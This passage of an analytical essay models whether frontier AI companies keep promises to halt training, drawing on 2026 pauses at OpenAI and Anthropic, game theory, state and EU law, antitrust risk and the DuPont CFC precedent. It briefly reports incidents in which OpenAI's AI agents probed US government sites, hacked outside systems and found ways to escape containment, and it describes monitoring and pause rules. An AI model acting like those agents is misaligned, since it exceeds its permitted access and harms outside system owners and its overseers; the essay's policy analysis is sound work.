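The halt's length is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates it from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days, but Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the decision to halt a few hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI stopped one run on the 20th and the rest on the 25th, which would mean the wider halt lasted only six days. OpenAI said on 23 October that training had resumed (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security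 overhaul*, 2026), so anyone relying on the announcement dates would have measured a halt of four weeks.

Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether the pause delayed a later release.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Couldn't rule out weapons threshold | Nothing announced | Training and release | None | Extra safeguards |
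| OpenAI, 2025 and February 2026 | High thresholds for biology, then cyber | Nothing announced | Training and release | None | Extra safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Early warning for cyber | Nothing announced | Training and release | None | None announced |
| OpenAI, from late July 2026 | Incident | Reinforcement learning on latest models; some use of tools | Other research and products | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Part of at most 45 days |
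| OpenAI, from 7 August 2026 | Couldn't rule out Critical cyber threshold | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | Up to about three and a half weeks | At most 27 days |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Incident | Training, evaluation and tool use for most capable models | Probably work on weaker models | 6 to 11 days | Unknown |
| Anthropic, disclosed November 2026 | No clause required it | Start of training for next model | Other work, presumably | At least six weeks | Unknown |

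### Two kinds of trigger

OpenAI's two-week pause began in late July, at least a week before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The threshold therefore can't have triggered the pause, although it may have made OpenAI more cautious about resuming. OpenAI nevertheless presents the summer's events as a single decision to slow down. It told reporters that its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the July incident, and it listed both the incident and Astra's cyber ability as reasons for them.

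The simulation needs to treat halts caused by thresholds differently from halts caused by incidents. A company can see a threshold coming and avoid the halt by finishing its safeguards early, as Anthropic did in 2025. An incident comes without that warning, and the company often learns which weakness it has to repair only when an AI agent finds it. The repair therefore begins on the day of the incident, so the halt nearly always lasts for some time. The forecaster should draw its length from a range of repair times.

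Incidents also need their own probability. A constant yearly chance is good enough for court orders but doesn't suit incidents well. OpenAI had never paused development over safety before July 2026, according to Forlini, and then it paused twice in about two months. More capable agents find more ways to escape containment, and running more of them creates more opportunities. The weekly chance of an incident should therefore rise with capability and the number of agents, and fall as containment improves. It shouldn't drop to zero after each halt, because the repairs after July were evidently incomplete. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

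OpenAI also has a rule for very short stops. If its monitoring raises a top-priority alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. A simulation with weekly steps can't represent these stops individually, but the forecaster can lower the normal pace, g, slightly to account for them and for the computing power the monitoring uses.

The Astra case is the only one that triggered a promise to stop development, and it is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept it. On the strictest reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development from 7 August until it was satisfied with the safeguards on 1 September, which it didn't do. On the most lenient reading, it only had to specify the safeguards, and it published a list of them on the first day. On a middle reading, based on the framework's requirement that safeguards reduce the risk during development,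 work that already has those safeguards can continue while the rest stops, and this is what OpenAI did. The middle reading seems the fairest, because the danger comes from the unprotected work. It also means that a threshold halt covers less work each week as the safeguards are extended, which a single value of s for the whole halt would miss.

### What Anthropic and Google did meanwhile

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that the companies had reversed roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public. It also noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

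Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Rivals carried on releasing models, and Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release. Google doesn't appear to have announced a halt, though it and the other frontier companies signed a public letter in favour of pacing development.

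Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, its own most cyber-capable model. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's release to this. Like a delayed release, restricted access hardly affects a timeline, because the company's own research continues.

Anthropic at some point delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which was longer than either of OpenAI's general pauses, but Amodei didn't disclose the delay until November. A forecaster relying on the companies' public statements in August would have concluded that OpenAI was halting and Anthropic was continuing, with no way of knowing how much Anthropic might hold back.

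Nothing that happened in the summer of 2026 suggests that a halt at one company makes its rivals halt at the same time. When one company halts in the simulation, the others should therefore continue at the same pace, unless the forecaster has a specific reason to link them.

### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can often confirm an incident because the owners of the affected systems also know about it. In September, the research organisation Transluce reported suspicious activity by agents that seemed to come from OpenAI before the company had confirmed it. Outsiders cannot confirm a halt in this way, because stopping a training run leaves no trace on other people's computers.

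OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, after the two weeks were over, but ABC News reported that day that the company "would pause" some training, so someone compiling a record from news reports could easily have counted one pause as two.

A company could also call a delay a safety pause when the real cause is a shortage of chips or a training run that went wrong. OpenAI reported in August that it had held back its largest run while smaller runs and product work continued, and a company short of chips would make the same choice. But OpenAI's new monitoring uses extra compute, which would be odd to add during a shortage. In September it also stopped evaluating its most capable models, which a shortage would not easily explain because evaluation needs far less compute than training.

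A failed run is also a poor explanation for the September pause, because a company with one bad run has no reason to stop all the others. Failure is harder to rule out for the large run that OpenAI held until 28 August. Astra's successful release doesn't rule it out, because the held run was for later versions. Still, no public evidence suggests that the run had failed, and OpenAI's account fits the dates. OpenAI also had to admit some embarrassing things about its security to give that account, and it would hardly have done so to cover up an ordinary delay.

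The cause of a two-week delay matters for forecasting the next halt, even though it doesn't change the delay itself. If the forecaster records a chip shortage as a safety halt, they will overestimate p. The model will also count the shortage twice, because slower compute growth already delays its milestone.

Better evidence would come from inside the company, such as records of when each run stopped and how its chips were used afterwards. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot programme in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will assess how well its models are aligned and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. This could help to show whether the safeguards justify ending a halt, but checking whether the halt took place is a different task. The pilot also began more than six weeks after the second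 pause ended. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had said he would grant.

OpenAI has also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A long halt in pretraining might appear as a flat stretch in that data. But in both cases OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which mostly improves abilities that perplexity doesn't measure, so a similar pause could fail to show up.

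### The range of scope and duration

The stops lasted from about a week to six weeks or a little more. They covered anything from part of the work on one model to most of the work on all of a company's best models. No company has published the share of its progress that stopped, so any figure for s is a guess. A range of 10 to 50% seems reasonable for OpenAI's two-week pause, and 50 to 90% for the September pause. With those guesses, the two pauses together were equivalent to 4 to 17 days of complete standstill. This leaves out the longer hold on the largest run and the paused work on Astra, which might add as much again.

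The record shows very little about whether companies comply. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. If OpenAI kept its promise over Astra, that single case gives a 90% interval for p of 22 to 97%. If the case counts as a broken promise, as it would on a strict reading, the interval is 3 to 78%. The intervals overlap so much that the case should barely change a forecast under either reading.

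The durations of past halts are only slightly better evidence. If the next halt came from the same process as OpenAI's three and Anthropic's delay, it would have a one in five chance of being the longest so far. But OpenAI's three happened within eleven weeks, and the September halt followed from a gap that the July repairs had left open, so they are closer to one observation than to three. The record also includes only the halts that companies chose to disclose, sometimes months later.

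All four were shorter than the gap between the frontier companies, which Amodei puts at a few months. Nobody has yet seen whether a company would keep a promise to halt if it would clearly lose the lead by doing so.

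## What would make a company keep a promise to halt?

A company may intend to halt when it makes its promise, but prefer to carry on once the conditions for halting are met. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. A government that doesn't want houses there announces that it will never build flood defences. People build houses anyway, because they know that the government will then build defences rather than let the houses flood. Refusing to build defences stops being the government's best policy once the houses are there, even though the government was sincere and has learned nothing new since its announcement.

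Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier examples, is in a similar position. Most of the benefits of its promise come early: safety-minded engineers join, customers trust it, and legislators see less need for a law. Amodei describes the effect on recruiting at Anthropic, where many people joined because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. By the time Larkfield's models cross the threshold, the engineers already work there. Halting then would delay the company by four months and gain it little except a reputation for next time. That reputation matters least close to the milestone, if the board believes that whoever reaches it first won't need anyone's trust afterwards.

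In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling proposed that someone making a promise should arrange beforehand to be worse off breaking it than keeping it. He pointed out that companies have a legal "right" to be sued, without which nobody would sign a contract with them. A published safety policy usually gives nobody the right to sue, and Anthropic could drop its pause clause in February 2026 because nothing outside the company required it to keep the clause.

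### Two companies and one threshold

Suppose Larkfield has an equally advanced rival, and models at both companies have just crossed the power-station threshold. Each company must choose whether to halt for four months. Each starts with 3 points, the value of an even race without danger. If only one halts, the other takes 2 points from it by gaining customers and position. Each company that continues without safeguards also lowers both companies' scores by 1 point, because an accident would hurt the whole industry. Larkfield's score comes first in each cell.

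| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Larkfield continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Larkfield and its rival would both rather have 3 points each than 1 each. But each scores one point more by continuing, whatever the other does, so neither halts. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the real companies in the summer of 2026.

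A company that continues gains 2 points in the race and loses 1 to danger. A company will therefore keep its promise if the danger to itself, plus any penalty for breaking the promise, exceeds what it would gain in the race. If Larkfield thought it would lose 3 points instead of 1 from an unprotected model, it would halt whatever its rival did. OpenAI's two general pauses of 2026 fit this rule, since each was short and followed an incident that had made the danger obvious.

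A penalty of more than 1 point also changes the result if both companies face it. If only Larkfield faces it, Larkfield halts and scores 0 while the rival scores 4. A board that foresees this won't make a binding promise.

A large lead, like a penalty, can make halting the better choice. If Larkfield is six months ahead, it will still be first after a four-month halt, so the 2 points don't pass to its rival. Larkfield then gets 2 points if it halts alone and 1 if both companies continue. The rival also does better by halting, because it can't win the race in four months and continuing would only add to the danger. If Larkfield's lead is only two months, the payoffs in the original table apply.

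Verification helps indirectly, if each company will resume work as soon as it catches the other working. Without that threat, Larkfield still scores 4 by continuing and 3 by halting, even if it can see that the rival has halted. With it, a cheat earns points at the 4-point rate until the rival notices and at the 1-point rate afterwards. If the rival notices halfway through the halt, the cheat scores 2.5, less than the 3 it would have scored by halting. A company that cheats from the first day gains only if the rival doesn't notice for more than two thirds of the halt, or about 2.7 months.

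A halt is harder to enforce in its last weeks, because a company that restarts shortly before the end has nothing to fear from being caught after the halt is over. A rival that expects this may restart even earlier. This is less of a problem when the halt ends once the safeguards are ready, rather than on a fixed date, because nobody knows exactly which weeks will be the last.

### The race to the precipice

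*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build a powerful AI, in which safety is a matter of degree. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's s is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe victory.

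Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth (1 − e) × s on average. To win instead, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and a victory at that level is worth s − Δ. It will do so if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore can't raise its safety level above Δ/e without risking defeat. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. If the lead then doubles to 0.4, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

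Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can raise the risk, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. To their surprise, they found that more information also raises the risk, because a team that knows how close its rivals are can cut its safety to exactly the level that wins.

Larkfield can sustain its halt more easily if it can confirm that the rival has stopped, but an inspection that also reveals how good the rival's models are may tempt Larkfield to restart. A good inspection scheme would show whether the rival's chips are training a model without revealing anything about the results. The race model leaves out contracts, fines and repeated dealings, so it is more useful for identifying what enforcement has to overcome than for predicting how a regulated industry would behave.

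### Boards, staff and shareholders

Of these companies, OpenAI may have the strongest formal internal power to stop a model. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained terms that let its safety and security committee require safety measures, including halting a release. But halting a release would hardly delay the milestone. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has some influence over changes to the company's safety policy but no duty to order a halt.

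A board's formal power can also fail when staff and investors won't accept its use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. A board that wanted to enforce an expensive promise to halt would need staff and investors to cooperate too, though the OpenAI dispute wasn't about such a promise.

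Employees can also push for a halt. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) traces that September's calls for a slowdown partly to a researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Warnings inside a company have a weaker record. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees who own shares also lose money if a halt lets a rival overtake their company, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that all safety-minded employees will want one.

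Investors seem the most likely to oppose a halt, though the little stock market evidence there is doesn't show this. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. But Amodei's essay also contained other news, and investors may have judged a six-week delay harmless. They might react very differently to a six-month halt.

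Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting such companies set the pace at all. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market, so even a sincere chief executive had strong reasons to keep going. The objection is fair, and it applies to any company in the lead. Financial incentives can occasionally favour delay, though. Basu reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", so for a while it would not have to explain a halt to new shareholders.

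### Outside auditors

Auditors can make cheating easier to detect. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check whether it follows its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the proposal without waiting for other companies, and evaluators had started work there by November.

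A bank supervisor who finds a serious problem has the backing of a regulator that can order the bank to stop, but an AI evaluator can only tell the company and perhaps the public. In the payoff table, evaluators shorten the time before a rival learns that a company is cheating, but they don't change the penalty.

Confirming that a whole industry has stopped would take more than a few evaluators. The think tank IFP recommends government research programmes, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre to develop ways of checking what AI chips are doing. Anyone expecting reliable verification in 2027 would have to believe this work will go very quickly.

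### What the law can compel

The three American state laws on frontier AI attach legal consequences to the policies that companies write for themselves, but none of them can be used to order a company to stop training.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that promises in its framework to halt and then doesn't has therefore broken the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped the ban in later amendments. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to California's law and adds annual independent audits from 2028, a first for a state,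 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. The laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a company with exactly that much takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, in under 18 hours. If a point in the payoff table is worth $1 billion, that fine is a thousandth of a point, and changing the decision would take more than a whole point. Embarrassment in court would add some pressure to keep the promise, and separate claims that the company had misled customers or shareholders might add more.

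The European Union can do more. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the AI Act behind the code is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. That would seriously hurt the company's business, but it wouldn't directly stop the company from training a model outside the EU.

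The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. It asks companies for four layers of checks, two of which are evaluations by outsiders and independent oversight at board level. Basu reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors could make a broken promise more visible, but the accord doesn't require anyone to promise a halt.

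| Instrument | Can it compel a halt? | Can it punish a company for breaking its own policy? | Can the company change the policy first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes, up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | Yes, up to $1 million for a first violation and more for later ones | Yes, on similar terms |
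| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | No | Probably, since it resembles California's law; audits from 2028 | Probably |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Not of training abroad; the Commission can take a model off the European market | Indirectly, if the breach also violates the Act | Yes, but it must send the new version to the regulator and still meet the Act |
| White House accord | No | No | Yes |

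### Rewriting the policy first

The last column of that table weakens the others. Suppose that the day after Larkfield's model fails its June test, the board raises the limit from five break-ins to eight and lets training continue. Under SB 53, Larkfield then has 30 days to publish the revised framework with a justification. In the meantime, it can't claim to still be following the old one, because the law also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. But revising the promise after failing the test is probably legal, as long as the new framework still covers what the statute requires.

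The law mainly catches companies that break a policy without first amending it. The simulation should therefore assign most of the probability of non-compliance to open revision, since lawyers will recommend it. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. Anthropic dropped its pause clause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and the timing may be a coincidence, but the next company to draft such a clause will ask its lawyers about the risk.

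A law that set the threshold would close this gap. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government be able to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. In November he asked for a legal speed limit on using new models to improve the next ones. Parekh, citing Reuters, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted on its own.

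Those figures give a rough idea of how much competition shortens the wait a willing company will accept on its own. Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to accept it too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares them to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He may well be right about the danger, but the small number is informative for a forecaster because it comes from a company that knows its own finances and wants to be seen as careful.

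### How well have companies kept cheaper promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight commitments those companies had made from 2023 onwards, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Because the method counts only public evidence, some of those companies may have had good security that they didn't disclose.

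Publishing a safety framework is the easiest of the 2024 Seoul commitments to check, and 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed had done so by late 2025. xAI issued a draft in February 2025 and said it would update it within three months, but took about six. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had specified a capability level at which they would pause development.

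Those scores measure the quality of the documents, not whether anyone followed them. The Seoul promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks was untested at the time, because no company had declared that its own model posed such risks.

The White House average of about 50% is a poor basis for setting p, because publishing a report takes a company a few weeks of staff time, while a halt could make it lose the lead. Suppose that breaking a promise would do between $100,000 and $1 billion of damage to a company's reputation, with a 25% chance for each of the four tenfold steps in that range, and that the company keeps any promise that costs less than the damage. Before seeing any evidence, the forecaster gives the company a 25% chance of keeping a promise that costs $100 million. If the company then keeps a promise that costs $1 million, this rules out only the lowest step, and the 25%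 rises to 33%.

If the company had broken the $1 million promise instead, the chance would have fallen to zero. Real companies are less consistent, but a broken cheap promise should still count for much more than a kept one. The poor score for model-weight security is a little worrying for the same reason. It was one of the more expensive commitments on the list, and security against theft is also among the safeguards a halted company may have to finish before resuming.

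### Halting together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories, who soon numbered over 1,300, included senior executives. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

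The letter contains no promise to halt. Its signatories, who know these companies well, refer to the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which suggests a low p for a halt by one company alone. IFP considers "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies. It suggests defining the term through if-then thresholds, above which companies would move people and chips from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to serving customers. IFP adds that AI progress under such a rule might still be much faster than it is today. A forecaster who hears that the industry has agreed to "pace" itself should therefore wait to see the thresholds before changing a forecast date.

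*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a more precise design. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops training it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. All of them also restrict access to similar models already on sale and hold back related publications. They resume once they have analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. If Larkfield and its rival both followed the scheme, six break-ins at Larkfield would halt both companies, and neither would take 2 points from the other.

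Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause by AI developers. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, hire a common auditor whose tests trigger the pause for everyone, or act under a legal requirement. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a company should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But it is much easier to agree that companies should pause than to expect that they will, and the survey covered only whether they should.

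The agreement between developers could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The Act forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court might rule it illegal without considering its purpose. Even if the court did consider the purpose, it might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused.

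Felstead also points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving, would prove to a court that an agreement existed. A shared auditor lowers the antitrust risk but doesn't remove it. A statute would remove most of it, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors.

In June, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories, though he doubted that everyone would agree. On 12 September, Amodei published his first pacing essay, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.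 Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them, arguing that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. A unilateral halt is therefore the legally safe kind, but it is also the kind that competition discourages most. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin, and Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The accord that the companies signed with Trump at the end of the month covered controls and audits but not a joint pause.

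Even the proposal under discussion was milder than a halt. Amodei wrote in September that pacing means taking enough time over safeguards and letting outsiders confirm them, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". If the companies reach an agreement, it is more likely to lower g for all of them than to reduce g to zero for a period.

### What should change the estimate

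The most useful indicator is the size of the company's lead relative to the length of the halt it has promised, which largely determines what the company stands to lose by halting. Statements by chief executives deserve little weight unless the company also takes a step that would be expensive to reverse.

| Observable fact | Raises p | Lowers p |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the nearest rival | Longer than the expected halt | Shorter, or shrinking |
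| Rivals' behaviour | They have stopped too, and outsiders can confirm it | They release stronger models during the halt |
| Law | A statute sets the threshold, or fines grow with revenue | Small fines, and freedom to amend the policy afterwards |
| Antitrust | The government grants a waiver for safety agreements | The subscribers win their case |
| Outside evaluators | They have wide access and may publish what they find | The company controls their access or their reports |
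| Changes to the policy | None as test results approach the threshold | The company loosens the threshold or the safeguards |
| Past promises | It kept one that cost it a lead or a lot of revenue | It broke one that would have been cheap to keep |
| Recent incidents | A serious one at the company itself | None for a long time |
| Use for idle chips | Customers are waiting for capacity | Chips would stand unused while the company pays for them |

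OpenAI's situation in September illustrates the last row. Siddiqui reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because customers were using Astra so heavily. During a halt, a company in that position can move chips from training to serving paying customers, and the added revenue offsets part of the loss from delayed research.

Several of these facts tend to change together. When a model nears the threshold, rivals are often close behind and the board is more likely to reconsider the policy. A forecaster who treats the rows as independent will therefore be too confident that the company will halt or too confident that it won't. It is better to estimate p for a few whole situations, such as a two-month lead with no binding law, than to add up separate adjustments for each row.

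## What do voluntary halts in other fields show?

AI developers have met a written threshold for halting development only once, with OpenAI's Astra, so a forecaster who wants more evidence has to look at other industries. DuPont's promise about the ozone layer is the closest match, because the company said years in advance that it would stop making a profitable product if a stated condition was met. In the other four cases below, the participants halted almost as soon as they announced it. Those cases are evidence about how long halts last, who joins them and what ends them, but much weaker evidence about whether a company keeps a promise when the condition is met years later.

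### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont then owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

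DuPont responded with a conditional commitment in a New York Times advertisement of June 1975. As quoted in Greenpeace's critical case study *Du Pont*, the company was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Maxwell and Briscoe quote another version, in which credible research had to demonstrate "a significant threat to health or the environment". Neither version specified how much ozone loss would trigger a halt or named anyone outside DuPont to judge the evidence. Two weeks after the advertisement, according to the Greenpeace paper, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish". If the quotation is accurate, the head of the company left to judge the evidence had already dismissed the theory, although Maxwell and Briscoe portray him as unusually willing to work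 with regulators.

DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the theory, and DuPont asked legislators to wait two or three years for results. In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory but advised the government to hold off on regulation, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*; DuPont carried on. By 1980 the Academy was predicting a 16% loss of ozone, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to extend its controls beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against the controls. But Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 suggested a loss of only 2 to 4%, so DuPont could fairly argue that the case had weakened.

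In 1985 British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists ran the models with growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice to cap production at existing levels, and in September 1986 the company publicly supported an international limit. It didn't concede that its condition had been met, and said in a position statement that it still saw "no immediate hazard to health or the environment" in current emissions.

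In March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%. One of those two scientists was the panel's only industry member. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, but the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* pointed out that the company gave no timetable.

The wording of DuPont's promise allows two readings. On a lenient reading, DuPont kept it by waiting for measured damage and then acting within days. On a strict reading, the Academy's 1976 report was already credible research, so DuPont was eleven and a half years late. A forecaster modeling DuPont in 1975 would therefore have needed a range of more than a decade for the trigger date, D, even with perfect foresight about the science.

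Waiting for measured damage was also a poor rule for CFCs. Nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere, so by the time ozone loss was measurable, more was certain to follow. AI companies' thresholds are better in this respect because they mostly refer to what a model can do in a test, before anyone has been harmed, although the company still judges the test.

### Why DuPont stopped when it did

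A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had settled the commercial question two years earlier, and their evidence is fairly convincing.

CFCs had become a mediocre business. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of aerosol products, stopped using them, and other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk. The industry was left with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for over a decade. DuPont's chemists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped funding the work in the early 1980s. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so no customer would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. Few companies had the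 engineering skill to make the substitutes, and DuPont expected to be one of the companies that benefited.

Rivals affected the timing too. European producers had kept selling CFCs for aerosols after the American restrictions, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. DuPont therefore backed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs, only once American officials could assure it that the Europeans wouldn't gain an advantage. It also had reason to prefer a treaty to domestic rules. The environmental group NRDC had sued the EPA and won a settlement requiring a decision on domestic production by 1986, and NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* says this raised the prospect of rules that would bind only American companies. In 1988 fear of rivals became a reason to leave sooner, when a DuPont vice-president argued that a competitor would announce its exit first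 if DuPont didn't.

Larkfield's halt ends when its safeguard is ready, whereas DuPont's couldn't begin until the substitute was expected soon, and DuPont had stopped working on the substitute. This supports making the compliance probability, p, depend on how close the company is to finishing its safeguards. It also suggests watching the safeguards budget, since a company that cuts it makes its promise harder to keep.

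### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The result is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but dropped the experiment after a colleague objected. A much easier method soon let many laboratories do such work. In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

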